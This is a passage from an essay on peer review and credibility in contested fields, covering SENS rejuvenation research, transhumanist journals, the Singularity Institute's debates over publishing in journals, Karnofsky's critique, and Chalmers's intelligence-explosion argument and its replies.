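De Grey missed his deadline of about 2016 for mice, and the full set of repairs still does not work in them. But one of the seven repairs, destroying senescent cells, has done well. SENS had included it from the start, and Fight Aging!'s *Why the Lingering Pockets of Hostility Towards SENS Rejuvenation Research?* (2016) cites studies of lifespan in mice as proof that it is a possible method of rejuvenation. These results put one of the objections in *EMBO Reports* out of date, that no part of the plan had ever lengthened an animal's life. They are little evidence for the other six repairs and no evidence for a lifespan of a thousand years.

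Both sides can claim some credit. De Grey promoted the idea of targeting senescent cells when few others did so in public. But Fight Aging! says he based it on evidence already available to scientists, which fits the complaint by Estep's team that SENS combined other people's sound work with de Grey's speculation. *EMBO Reports* and *Technology Review* published judgements on SENS as a whole, but no single judgement could have been right about both senescent cells and the timetable. *Cellular Senescence*, a 2021 review, calls SENS highly controversial and says many people dismiss it as science fiction, but describes treatments aimed at senescent cells as among the most promising routes to longer life.

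Mainstream researchers now use a list, the Hallmarks of Aging, that resembles de Grey's. *Why SENS makes sense*, a supporter's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, stresses the similarity. García-Barranquero and Pérez-González agree that the two lists have much the same theoretical basis, but they find that *The Hallmarks of Aging* asks for stronger evidence. A process counts as a hallmark only if it appears in normal ageing, making it worse speeds ageing up, and easing it slows ageing down. Supporters of SENS tend to blame a lack of funding when evidence for a treatment is thin. *The Hallmarks of Aging* also aims mainly to keep people healthy for longer and does not promise to reverse ageing.

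### Who counts as a peer

The Challenge also exposed a disagreement over who was qualified to judge SENS. Estep complained that the judges had selected themselves from a large pool the magazine had invited, and that none had the relevant expertise. Michael Finkel reports in a magazine profile of de Grey that some researchers on ageing thought merely calling him a gerontologist, or a peer, tainted the profession.

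Yet Estep's team were not consistent about expertise. They wrote in their entry that only people with many years of specialised training could judge cutting-edge science. After the judges' verdict, Estep appealed to the magazine's readers, who he thought could see for themselves that de Grey had misdescribed the evidence. He was partly right, because almost anyone can check whether a source says what an author claims, but only a specialist is likely to know which sources the author has left out.

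De Grey had a journal of his own. He edited *Rejuvenation Research*, which published the proceedings of his 2005 conference. The journal did print his critics. Its winter 2006 issue carried a critique by Warner, who concluded that SENS was so unlikely to succeed that nobody should pursue it. De Grey praised its measured tone in *SENS is hard, yes, but not too hard to try* (2006) and argued that it contained errors of fact and logic. The same issue included his answer to other critics, *Is SENS a farrago?* (2006). Warner's own standards for an opponent were less strict than the *EMBO Reports* statement suggests. After debating de Grey at a meeting of gerontologists, he invited him to write up his talk for publication, according to Times Higher Education's *Do you want to live to be 800?*

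An editor can pass papers about his own theory to a colleague, but he usually has a say in choosing the colleague. Readers of *Rejuvenation Research* would want to know who chose the referees for papers on SENS and whether any of those referees doubted it. Acceptance there was weaker evidence for SENS than acceptance by a journal whose editor had no stake in it. The decision to publish Warner's critique is easier to trust, since the editor had no obvious motive to print it unless he thought it worth answering.

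Transhumanists founded the *Journal of Transhumanism* in 1998 and later renamed it the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies publishes it, and its masthead describes it as peer-reviewed. Ben Goertzel, who builds AI systems intended to match or exceed human intelligence, reviewed the work of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky there in *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (2015). He thought they had good arguments that advanced AI could turn out terribly, but accused them of exaggeration because they often wrote as if they had shown that it was likely to. Goertzel had organised a conference with Bostrom, but his objection was about as useful as any an outside referee could have made.

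Goertzel also wrote that he agreed with them on several "fairly 'basic'" points that most of the scientific community did not accept. He spent little time defending these points before discussing where the three disagreed. Many AI researchers of the time would have started with the basic points, including how soon machines might reach human-level intelligence. When a journal's authors and referees share an outlook, peer review can be rigorous in other respects but leave their shared premises unexamined.

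Readers should rely less on a journal's decisions when its referees share a premise with the papers they review. Suppose a reader thinks the premise has a 20% chance of being true, and that a paper's conclusion, which requires the premise, has a 30% chance of being true if the premise holds. The conclusion then has a 6% chance overall. Careful referees might test the argument well enough to raise the 30% to 90%, which would raise the overall chance to 18%. It cannot go above 20% until somebody tests the premise.

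Defenders of such journals reply that every specialty begins this way. The first people able to referee a new subject are those who found it worth studying, and few of them will think it nonsense. Most researchers on ageing, for example, believe that people can control it to some degree, though many scientists once considered it inevitable. Reviewers also do not always favour work close to their own field. In the experiment with medical research proposals, they gave such proposals lower scores.

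The reply explains why the first referees are sympathisers, but homeopaths, who also have a peer-reviewed journal, could say the same. A new specialty becomes more credible when people who don't share its hopes can test its claims and they confirm some of them. This happened with senescent cells, which many research groups with no commitment to SENS now study. It is harder for claims about superintelligence because no experiment comparable to a mouse study can yet test them, so newer venues such as the Alignment Journal will have to look for sceptical referees instead.

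### Carrico's criticism

Dale Carrico, who has a doctorate in rhetoric, spent much of 2007 attacking transhumanist writing on his blog, Amor Mundi. He thought transhumanists relied too much on one another's opinions. In the comments on the post *The Superlative Summary* (2007), an anonymous reader known as Utilitarian summarised Carrico's views in ten points. The fourth was that many transhumanists "underweight the evidentiary value of mainstream skepticism" about developing life extension and AI in the near term. The wording is the reader's, but Carrico followed the discussion and did not dispute it.

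Utilitarian said the point "seems correct". He named Goertzel as one of those who had made extreme claims about the near future for years. When another commenter quoted Goertzel's estimate that about $5 million would be enough to create the singularity, he called such statements ridiculous. But he said he had already lowered his own estimates to allow for the history of AI and the mixed opinions of computer scientists, and he would not lower them again because of Carrico's scepticism unless Carrico gave a new argument. This is right in principle, since nobody should count the same evidence twice. However, he gave no figures from before or after the adjustment, so no one could tell whether it was large enough.

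The other commenter, jimf, doubted that transhumanists could assess their own claims impartially, because he thought the movement was a cult whose leader no one could challenge. Utilitarian replied that its best-known thinkers criticised one another, that it had no single leader, and that Bostrom had published in leading academic journals. Carrico agreed that Bostrom was an original thinker worth taking seriously, but complained that he gave "completely undeserved respectability" to people like Yudkowsky. Carrico refused to discuss when superintelligence might arrive, or whether it was possible, until its advocates persuaded him that they knew what "intelligent" meant.

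That is a demand for a definition, which a referee could reasonably make without requiring anybody to defer to mainstream opinion. How much weight that opinion deserves depends partly on whether the sceptics have examined the claim. Jimf suspected that "the really smart people simply have better things to do" than study transhumanist arguments. If he was right, their silence was weak evidence against those arguments, much as a scientist's refusal to read SENS would have been weak evidence against de Grey.

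Utilitarian offered to pay for a professional survey of opinion among AI researchers, like those carried out on global warming. Two years later Goertzel, his father and Seth Baum surveyed experts at a conference in Washington on artificial general intelligence. People who travel to such a conference are likely to think that the subject has a future, so the survey left out most of the sceptics Carrico had in mind.

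## The Singularity Institute's dispute over journals, 2011–2012

Defenders of transhumanism could answer Carrico by pointing to Bostrom's journal articles, but Eliezer Yudkowsky had none. In 2000 Yudkowsky, who is largely self-taught, helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small charity that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It worked on what he called Friendly AI, a very powerful AI whose goals are compatible with what people want. He explained his ideas in long papers that the institute published itself, such as *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), and later on the discussion site Less Wrong, where his main series of posts, the Sequences, runs to more than a million words.

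Early in 2011 Luke Muehlhauser, who had just left an IT job to write about Friendly AI, urged the institute to try publishing in journals. In *How SIAI could publish in mainstream cognitive science journals* (Muehlhauser, 2011), he reported that he had read about 80% of the literature on machine ethics, the study of how to make machines behave ethically, and thought it had still not caught up with Yudkowsky's ideas from about 2001. He partly blamed the institute, which had no papers in established peer-reviewed journals after ten years. He wrote that its researchers could work faster without writing for journals, but that they had not shared their advances in a form academics would read.

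The institute did have some reviewed work. *Three new papers on AI risk*, a Less Wrong post from 2012, lists three earlier papers by Yudkowsky that had passed peer review as chapters in academic books. But Ben Goertzel co-edited one of the books and Bostrom co-edited the other, and both men already took the subject seriously.

Muehlhauser gave five reasons to publish in journals. Donors would value the institute more, since many of them knew the difference between a conference paper and a journal article. Its views would look less like those of a cult. Staff would spend less time explaining why nobody should simply program an AI to maximise human happiness, because they could give people a short article with references. Able academics might start working on the problem. The fifth reason, and the only one that concerns finding mistakes, was that publication would invite criticism, some of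 it valid. Muehlhauser added it to the post after a reader told him he had left out what should be the main purpose of any publication.

### Rewriting a paper for a journal

Muehlhauser used Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* as his example. The institute had issued it in May 2004, according to *AI risk bibliography (draft)*. Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should act on the wishes people would share if they "knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people they wished to be and "had grown up farther together".

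A journal version would have started with earlier work. In 2004 there were only about two dozen publications on how to design an AI's goals so that it behaves ethically, and writers used different names for the subject, such as "artificial morality" and "computational ethics." Muehlhauser would have cited these publications, chosen a term and defined it. He later pointed out that Yudkowsky's paper cites nobody, although philosophers had discussed some of the same questions for centuries.

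Some of his other changes are simple translations. Yudkowsky wrote about the "spread" and "muddle" of a person's extrapolated volition, which a philosopher would call its uncertainty and inconsistency. Replacing these words would have made the paper easier for outsiders to read without changing its argument.

The word "volition" is a harder case. Yudkowsky explained it with two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. You choose box A because you guess that the diamond is there, but it is in box B, so in a sense you want box B. Philosophers already called this an "informed desire", and Muehlhauser saw no need for a new term. The established term would also have led readers to a large literature of objections. One is that nobody could be fully informed about every life open to them, because living some lives makes it impossible to know what others are like from the inside. When Muehlhauser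 mentioned the standard objections in the comments, a reader looked them up and recognised some of their own objections to Yudkowsky's theory. Muehlhauser did not know whether Yudkowsky could answer them. He thought Yudkowsky's version was more ambitious than any other he had seen, and probably more problematic as a result.

His most serious criticism was that Yudkowsky used "extrapolating" to mean two different things. In the box example, your goal of getting the diamond stays the same, and extrapolation only corrects your belief about how to get it. But growing up farther together could change your goals. If U is what a person values and b is what the person believes, the first kind of extrapolation keeps U and replaces b with the truth, while the second replaces U with U′, the values that a different upbringing or long reflection would have produced.

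The two kinds of extrapolation can lead the AI to act differently, even in Yudkowsky's own example. Suppose that a wiser version of you, brought up among different people, would not care about diamonds. The AI should give you box B under the first kind of extrapolation, but need not under the second. The first kind is much easier to defend, because you can open box B and agree that it was the one you wanted. If the AI acts on U′, you may well object, and what it does will depend on which upbringing and how much reflection its designers had in mind. An author who uses one word for both kinds can argue convincingly for the first and appear to have justified the second. Better vocabulary alone would not solve this, because the second kind needs its own argument.

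Yudkowsky may not have been confused himself. According to Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky agreed that the distinction was useful and said he had left it out because the paper did not go into enough detail about carrying out the proposal. But Muehlhauser, a supporter who knew the field, had tried to read the paper several times and given up in confusion before he fully understood it.

In the comments on the first post, Yudkowsky agreed that the paper needed rewriting, but he didn't want to rewrite it for philosophers. He had tried to read one of the main papers on informed desire, by David Sobel, and stopped after a couple of pages because he found it unreadable. He wrote that his audience was the general public and competent researchers on artificial general intelligence, and that philosophers with something to contribute could say it in plain English. He would also reject any philosophy that did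 not take naturalism for granted, because nobody could turn it into a computer program. Yudkowsky was filtering his reading much as academics filtered theirs, and by judging Sobel on his prose, he risked missing good objections to his own proposal.

Muehlhauser agreed about Sobel's prose but replied that journals such as *Minds and Machines* were read by the AI researchers Yudkowsky wanted to reach. Yudkowsky also said the institute lacked the staff to publish in journals, since only he and his colleague Carl Shulman could write such papers and he was busy with a book. If so, the institute's absence from journals is weak evidence about the quality of its work, although an outsider would have had only Yudkowsky's statement as evidence of this.

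### The Time Cube remark and Perelman's proof

In April 2011 Muehlhauser put the opposite case in *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals* (Muehlhauser, 2011), a very short post that gave four reasons. Articles on websites seemed to have had more attention and influence than journal articles. Journal articles took a lot of time, money and expertise. They also had to get past reviewers' biases and journals' bias against novelty. Finally, it was easier to work with established academics who had already done this, as Shulman was doing. When a reader asked for a fuller argument, Muehlhauser said he would probably not take the time to write one.

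Readers offered evidence both for and against the first reason. One had just read a Rutgers University philosophy dissertation whose author named three inspirations: John Stuart Mill, John Rawls and Yudkowsky's self-published *Creating Friendly AI*. Another found on Google Scholar that Yudkowsky's two chapters in Bostrom's book had overtaken his much older online introduction to Bayesian reasoning. A third pointed out that Bostrom's preprints had presumably later appeared in journals, in which case their popularity online was no argument against submitting them.

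One reader had heard a much stricter view from a speaker at the Northeast Conference on Science and Skepticism. In the reader's paraphrase, the speaker said that people who haven't passed peer review almost certainly can't, and that unpublished work deserves no better treatment than "the ramblings of the Time Cube guy". Time Cube was a website whose author claimed that four days take place at once during each rotation of the Earth. The speaker's first claim would be reasonable in a field where nearly everyone submits to journals, but it was a poor guess about the institute, which had hardly tried. Muehlhauser likewise said that he had never published in a philosophy journal, largely because he had never submitted anything to one.

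The speaker's argument is stronger when applied to a large pile of unread manuscripts, since most unreviewed theories about the fate of the world are probably wrong. But a reader who has opened one can see whether it resembles the work of a crank, such as the Time Cube website.

Another commenter made the milder claim that unpublished work might be correct but is not science. Someone replied by citing the example of the Russian mathematician Grigori Perelman. He proved the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about the shape of three-dimensional spaces, in preprints he posted online in 2002 and 2003 and did not submit to a journal. A third commenter replied that other mathematicians' accounts of the proof had since appeared in a refereed book and a journal. The Clay Mathematics Institute waited until 2010 to offer Perelman its prize because its rules require a solution to stand unchallenged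 in refereed form for some years.

Both sides had a point. Perelman's proof was correct before any referee saw it, and mathematicians were right to read it. But specialists spent years checking it before they accepted it, which was a harder test than ordinary refereeing. They could eventually agree on whether each step followed, whereas experts who spent as long on *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* might still disagree about what a better-informed humanity would want.

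One participant objected that one remarkable exception does not refute a rule of thumb, since very few papers that appear only as preprints are comparable to Perelman's. Another answered that the same is true of journal papers. Somebody also asked whether anyone would have noticed the proof if Perelman had been unknown. In reply, someone gave the example of Srinivasa Ramanujan, a self-taught Indian mathematician who sent his theorems to three academics at Cambridge in 1912 and 1913. Only G. H. Hardy saw how good they were, and nobody knows how many people like Ramanujan gave up before they reached a reader like Hardy.

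Another reader defended peer review because it improves papers. In this reader's experience, an author who answers a detailed list of criticisms usually ends up with a much better paper. Referees also stop authors from misdescribing rival theories or reviewing earlier work selectively, faults that readers outside the subject can't easily detect.

The same thread quotes an essay, *The Singularity as Religion*, which complained that many believers in the singularity seemed uninterested in research, such as writing for peer-reviewed journals. The essay compared them to what the physicist Richard Feynman called cargo cult science, work that looks like science but lacks what makes science succeed. One commenter replied that the rat psychologists Feynman had in mind did publish papers. The essay's better complaint was that nobody could test the believers' claims until some indefinite time in the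 future, a problem that submitting them to journals would not have solved.

### Eleven complaints about papers

Muehlhauser joined the institute's staff in September 2011 and became its executive director in November. On 20 June 2012 another contributor to Less Wrong posted an essay arguing that academic papers were a terrible way to discuss Friendly AI. Muehlhauser replied 31 minutes later, linking to both of his posts from 2011 and saying he no longer agreed with either.

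The essayist's first complaint was that papers take months or years to appear, while a blog post gets comments within hours. Muehlhauser quickly replied that the institute posted most of its papers online as soon as they were written, and that nobody was waiting for papers before moving the theory forward. He said he had covered more ground the day before, in a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky and two others, than they could have put into twenty pages.

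The next two complaints were that paywalls of $30 or more an article shut out readers without a university library, and that hardly anyone reads academic work. Muehlhauser replied that the institute and Bostrom put all their papers on their own websites, where far more people read them than in the journals. The sixth complaint was that it is hard to get people to read papers. Muehlhauser said it was harder to get them to read the Sequences. The essayist called this comparison unfair because a paper is much shorter, and Muehlhauser dropped the point.

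The fourth complaint was that papers rarely win people over to philosophical arguments. The essayist could not remember ever being convinced by a paper. Muehlhauser had been asking people who worked on preventing human extinction how they came to the subject, and many credited Yudkowsky's two book chapters or Bostrom's paper *Astronomical Waste*. He named two of them, Nick Beckstead and Jason Matheny. This answers the complaint, but people can be persuaded of something false. Muehlhauser also asked only people who had joined the cause, which left out anyone who read the same papers and was unconvinced.

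The essayist also complained that papers carry no prestige outside a small part of society. Muehlhauser replied that the institute was unusually concerned with that part. He added that he wrote papers mainly because the form made him write clearly, structure his argument and cite other work. By contrast, he thought that every other paragraph of an online debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson could be read in about five ways, and that the debate had no references to help readers check it.

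The essayist also complained that academia selects for conformity and that neither the Less Wrong community nor its ideas had come from there. Muehlhauser replied that plenty of journals would probably take the institute's papers and that several important supporters had arrived through papers. He added, correctly, that every new area of research starts in conversations and mailing lists before it reaches journals, but the essayist thought this only showed that papers were a bad way to develop ideas in other fields too.

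The tenth complaint was that authors state their conclusion in the abstract and then argue for it, so they are defending a position instead of looking for the truth. Muehlhauser did not answer this, but several researchers replied that authors usually write the abstract last. One of them thought the real problem was that negative results are hard to publish, so authors make their findings look better than they are.

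Finally, the essayist called academic moderation strict, partly random and badly run. Referees often know the author's name and may favour prestigious universities. The planted-error studies and the NeurIPS experiments support the complaints that reviewers miss errors and that chance affects their decisions, although the study with 420 medical reviewers found that hiding authors' names did not help them find more weaknesses. Muehlhauser replied that referees had sent comments on two of his chapters, and that he had used the helpful ones, ignored the rest and ended up with much better papers. He expected that *Communications of the ACM*, a leading computing magazine, might reject an article he had written with Bostrom for being too philosophical, in which case they would try elsewhere. If a journal wanted thirty hours of changes that the authors did not think improved a paper, the institute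 would not bother with it.

Most academics don't have that freedom. The essayist mentioned a graduate student who had spent hundreds of hours over a full year getting something published. Muehlhauser explained that academics' careers depend on particular journals, while his staff's careers did not. But authors who are free to leave any journal can also avoid a referee's valid criticism. Their readers benefit only from the criticisms the authors liked, and have less reason to treat publication as certification of a paper's quality.

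The essayist then asked Muehlhauser why the institute published papers. Muehlhauser said he wanted to interest clever people whom methods that took fewer resources did not reach, save time on private explanations, gain some credibility, show that the institute could do serious research, and make himself write more clearly. He noted that he had not thought of producing original research as a reason. He also did not mention inviting criticism, the reason he had added in 2011, though he did say that peer review often improved the final product.

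Muehlhauser's case for papers is therefore mostly about getting people to read them. He pointed out that famous physicists receive several supposed unifications of quantum theory and relativity every month, and that checking whether the author bothered with peer review helps them choose among these. The essayist suspected that most people who cited a lack of peer review would have ignored the institute anyway, and asked for examples of readers it had won over. Muehlhauser said he was not yet free to share the evidence. The essayist suggested writing blog posts with good structure and citations instead. Muehlhauser thought that would take far more effort than it sounded, and that anyone who had done the work might as well turn it into a paper.

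### Two appeals to outsiders

Some critics wanted outside scrutiny but did not insist on journals. Alexander Kruel, a regular critic of the institute on Less Wrong, argued that anyone with an extraordinary idea outside their own field should ask experts to review it before announcing it. If the experts disliked the idea, he said, it might still be true, but its author should look for more evidence before starting a movement and asking for money. Kruel also claimed that the institute's arguments had attracted no academic interest at all. He withdrew that claim after another commenter pointed out that recent editions of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook, discussed them.

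Kruel also consulted experts, and said he had written to more than 400 AI researchers and computer scientists. The replies he quoted were scathing. One correspondent thought the institute's supporters had added some mathematics to their fantasies to make them look respectable. Another called them bright people who had never outgrown science fiction. These replies are evidence that some experts rejected the institute's claims, but Kruel chose which ones to quote, and most of the people he quoted did not identify a step in the argument that fails. The most useful criticism came from a correspondent who described the claims as highly specific speculation that lacked evidence and needed many things to be true together. A referee could have asked the institute to list those things and defend each one.

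In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who ran the charity evaluator GiveWell with a colleague, posted a critique titled *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* on the forum Less Wrong. People had repeatedly asked him to assess the institute. Before posting the critique, he sent a draft to Muehlhauser and several other readers, including Kruel, Beckstead and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. The essay was not refereed, but it had probably had more readers before publication than most journal articles do.

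Karnofsky's first objection was that even an AI designed to be Friendly would be extremely dangerous. He imagined 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people checking a formal argument from the institute that its design was safe. He still put the chance of disaster above 90%, because nobody would have tested the theory by experiment. He admitted he had no tight argument for this figure, but if he was even roughly right, no amount of peer review could have made the plan safe.

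Karnofsky's second objection was that the institute ignored the difference between a tool and an agent. A tool such as Google Maps works out the best route and displays it, and the user decides whether to follow it. An agent would work out the best action and carry it out. He saw no reason why a very intelligent AI could not be a tool, and he thought a tool would be much safer. His third objection was that the institute's scenario depended on a sudden jump from specialised programs to an AI that was better than people at everything. He thought this unlikely and had not seen anyone argue for it publicly.

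Supporters had told Karnofsky that the best short statement of the institute's position was *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, by Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012). He found that it briefly considered an AI that only answers questions, but otherwise assumed that a very intelligent AI would be an agent. The institute counted this chapter among its peer-reviewed papers. Its referees had either missed the assumption or thought it needed no defence, and Karnofsky, a charity evaluator, questioned it after reading much of the institute's public writing. Whether tools are safer is a separate question, and Yudkowsky disputed that they are in a long reply about a month later. Muehlhauser had commented on Karnofsky's draft that its complaints, including the one about tools, were either correct or "not addressed by SI in clear argumentative writing". The institute's conversations had not produced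 a clear written answer.

Karnofsky was deciding whether to recommend donations, so he also examined the institute itself. He thought it published little for the size of its staff. He wanted impressive people to endorse its specific views, and had found no such endorsement from its two best-known supporters, Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. He also wanted achievements that outsiders could recognise, such as a commercially successful invention. A thief had taken $118,803 from the institute, more than a fifth of its $541,080 budget for 2009. Donors should ask about a loss like that, which a referee reviewing the institute's papers would not have done.

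He did not accept that a tiny chance of preventing extinction was enough to justify a donation. He thought that reducing the risk of global catastrophes was a promising cause, but that withholding money from the institute would probably do more for its mission than donating. To give the institute a chance to change his mind, he promised to read up to 50,000 words of its official replies, far more attention than an author can expect from a journal.

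### What the institute published

Muehlhauser replied with a list of recent improvements, beginning with peer-reviewed papers. He was directing a dozen of them and had hired remote researchers to do most of the work, leaving him 5% to 20% of the hours. The institute had also contracted the philosopher Rachael Briggs to explain timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's theory of rational choice, in a leading philosophy journal. Briggs, a specialist who knew the literature, would do the kind of translation that Muehlhauser had recommended for *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*.

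According to *Three new papers on AI risk*, the institute's staff and associates published five peer-reviewed papers between 2000 and 2011, three in books and two in the proceedings of a conference on artificial general intelligence. The post listed eight more expected in 2012. According to an update, eight did appear that year, but only four were from the original list. Those four were the institute's first journal articles. Shulman and Bostrom wrote about evolutionary arguments on the difficulty of AI in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, Kaj Sotala had two papers in the *International Journal of Machine Consciousness*, and Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox wrote about safety engineering in the philosophy journal *Topoi*.

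Publishers' delays pushed the other four forecast papers into 2013, including the three chapters for *Singularity Hypotheses*, a Springer volume dated 2012. Four conference papers made up the difference. The total also depended partly on how the institute counted, since seven of the eight papers had no author who was a research fellow for the whole year. Associates wrote four of them, and Sotala, whom the institute hired only in late 2012, wrote or co-wrote three.

 

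By the end of 2012 the institute was also measuring unpublished work in papers. In November Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and two others spent a week on a mathematical problem related to Friendly AI. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) announced a significant result, which the four participants estimated to be "the equivalent of 1-3 papers if published".

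## Singularity arguments published in academic venues

David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, defended the idea of an intelligence explosion in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* in 2010. He suspected that its speculative flavour had put other academics off, which he thought was a shame. He set the argument out in numbered premises so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false. Shulman and Bostrom's reply to him was one of the Singularity Institute's first journal articles.

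### Chalmers's argument, premise by premise

Chalmers distinguished three levels of machine intelligence. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

1. Within centuries, there will be AI.
2. If there is AI, AI+ will follow within decades.
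3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow within decades.
4. So there will be AI++ within centuries, give or take an extra one for the later steps.

Every line of Chalmers's argument includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop the research. Chalmers kept the definition narrow because the conclusion would be almost trivially true if anything that prevented a singularity counted as a defeater.

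Chalmers relied mainly on brain emulation for premise 1, meaning a simulation detailed enough to reproduce roughly how a brain behaves. He argued that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it before long, and that the emulation will be an AI. Philosophers had already attacked each step. J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem that people are more sophisticated than any machine. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose argued that no computer could emulate human thought, and John Searle and Ned Block argued that a successful emulation might still have no mind. Chalmers replied that an AI need not be a conventional computer, and that if the brain depends on unusual quantum processes, as Penrose believes, engineers could build a machine that uses them too. He set aside Searle's and Block's objections by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour, since a machine with superintelligent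 outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious. His second argument for premise 1 was that evolution produced intelligence, so an artificial version of evolution should be able to do the same.

Premise 2 depends on extendible methods, which people can improve further after an initial success. Prinz (2012), one of the commentators, gave two examples in his summary of the argument: running a simulated brain faster than a human one, and simulating evolutionary pressure for ever greater intelligence. Only the second would qualify under Chalmers's definitions, because he stipulated that greater speed alone does not make a machine more intelligent.

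Premise 3 fills a gap in Good's version. Chalmers assumed that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He also defined his series of machines so that each exceeds the last by at least a fixed amount δ. After n steps the total gain is at least n × δ, which passes any target if n is large enough. Gains that keep halving, as in the objection to Good's argument, don't fit this definition because they eventually fall below any fixed δ. Chalmers's argument doesn't show that real machines would keep gaining δ, but it states the assumption explicitly enough for critics to dispute it.

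Writing for academics also made the claim milder. In 1996 Yudkowsky had predicted a singularity by 2021, an estimate he later dropped, and Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2030. Chalmers thought the main obstacle was software. He would have been surprised by human-level AI within thirty years, but thought it more likely than not before 2100. A prediction of "within centuries" is much easier to defend than a date in the 2020s, but it gives governments less reason to act now.

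### Twenty-six replies

In 2012 the journal published 26 replies over two issues, followed by a response from Chalmers. The contributors included nine philosophers, eight AI researchers, and people from other fields ranging from neuroscience to cultural studies. Chalmers counted about four wholehearted supporters, about eleven sympathisers, three mild sceptics and seven outright sceptics.

Chalmers called his attempt to make sceptics name the premise they reject a partial success. By his account, only three of the seven outright sceptics engaged with the premises in detail. Three of the others, Susan Greenfield, Francis Heylighen and Chris Nunn, worried that AI would lack understanding, a body or a culture. Chalmers replied that his argument does not equate intelligence with processing information. A reader can replace "intelligence" with "understanding" throughout the argument and ask again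 which premise fails. Engineers could also give a machine a body and companions if it needed them.

Arkady Plotnitsky questioned premise 1 because he thought the brain might be too complex to emulate before long. Chalmers answered with his generous timetable, which allowed the rest of this century for simulating cells and their connections, another century for anything else in the brain that matters, and one more for the body and its surroundings. He admitted that these "seat-of-the-pants estimates are not science".

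The AI researcher Drew McDermott, whom Chalmers had thanked for comments on the original article, disputed premise 3. He raised the same objection about shrinking gains, and Chalmers answered that his definition of δ already excluded them. The answer is correct, but McDermott can still deny that the next machine in the series will ever exist, and Chalmers agreed that this was open to question. The journal also fell short of providing a reliable permanent record, because its editors printed a faulty draft after a misunderstanding with McDermott, who put a corrected version on his own website.

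Selmer Bringsjord used the theory of computation to argue that AI can never lead to AI++, because an ordinary computer can never create a machine that computes things no ordinary computer can. Chalmers replied that the abilities of mice, apes and Einstein may all fall within what ordinary computers can do. He added that Bringsjord had given no reason to think people are near the top of that range, so AI++ might also fall well within it.

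The most effective objection came from Shulman and Bostrom, who took superintelligence very seriously but questioned the argument from evolution. Even if intelligence evolves on hardly any planets, anyone who can ask the question must live on one where it did, so the fact that it evolved here is little evidence of how hard it is to produce. Chalmers had some answers, including that intelligence seems to have evolved separately in octopuses, but he gave the argument only a secondary role and relied mainly on emulation to support premise 1. Two sympathetic readers thus got an author to downgrade one of his arguments in print, although critics worry that referees who share a paper's outlook will go easy on it.

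Robin Hanson complained that the conclusion was too weak to matter, since human intelligence is rising anyway. IQ scores had been going up by about three points a decade, which Chalmers calculated would add 90 points in 300 years. That might reach AI+ but falls far short of the gap between a mouse and a human. McDermott and the philosopher Daniel Dennett thought people should worry about other things, such as environmental catastrophe or dependence on the internet. Chalmers answered that even a 1% chance of a singularity in the next century would justify a hundred or so people thinking hard about it. A reader can accept this claim about what deserves attention while rejecting any of the three premises.

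### Tipler's contribution

One of the four wholehearted supporters was the physicist Frank Tipler, whose paper in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* appalled many of the Less Wrong users who read it. In the thread *Journal of Consciousness Studies issue on the Singularity*, one reader objected that Tipler derived quantum mechanics from Newton, insisted that the universe is closed when most cosmologists think otherwise, and based a system of ethics on a Feynman quotation. The reader asked, "This was a peer-reviewed journal, right?" Another noticed that Tipler relied on the aether, the medium that physicists once thought carried light, and said that an experiment had ruled it out in 1887.

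A defender of Tipler responded by citing more journal articles. Tipler and a co-author had argued in a physics journal that general relativity is itself an aether theory, and Tipler later published on quantum mechanics in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The same defender believed that Tipler's cosmology matched the one in the New Testament. Only the physics can settle the dispute, but anyone who judged by venue alone would have to side with Tipler against his anonymous critics.

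A commenter who knew philosophy journals offered a likely explanation. Editors often solicit the papers in a special issue and correct them far less than a leading journal would correct an unsolicited article. The commenter did not know whether that had happened here, but the editors had solicited the replies to Chalmers. Readers could therefore infer less from the journal's name about Tipler's paper than about an ordinary article in it.

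Readers in the thread also returned to whether the Singularity Institute should want to publish in philosophy journals. One thought that association with this kind of thinking would not help the institute. Another disagreed, arguing that if work like Tipler's can pass peer review, outsiders will probably think even worse of people who never tried it or failed.

### Critics in the same volume

The journal *Futures* had already printed objections beside a contested claim about machine intelligence. In *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*, Bostrom answered five commentators there on his claim that machines had a substantial probability of outsmarting humans within 50 years. One of them, Ellen Jenkins, had objections but agreed that the scenario deserved serious attention.

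*Singularity Hypotheses*, a 2012 Springer volume edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues, printed responses alongside its chapters. The Singularity Institute's staff wrote chapters for it to reach academic readers. Nineteen chapters follow the editors' overview, and 17 of them are directly followed by at least one response, with 21 responses in all. The editors often picked a respondent from the other side of the debate. Hanson responded to Muehlhauser and Salamon, and the philosopher Colin Allen to Yudkowsky. Believers in the singularity responded to most of the six chapters in the part headed "Skepticism". Vinge responded to three, including one in which Bringsjord and two co-authors called belief in the singularity "fideistic", meaning that it rests on faith. Kurzweil and Yudkowsky responded to one each.

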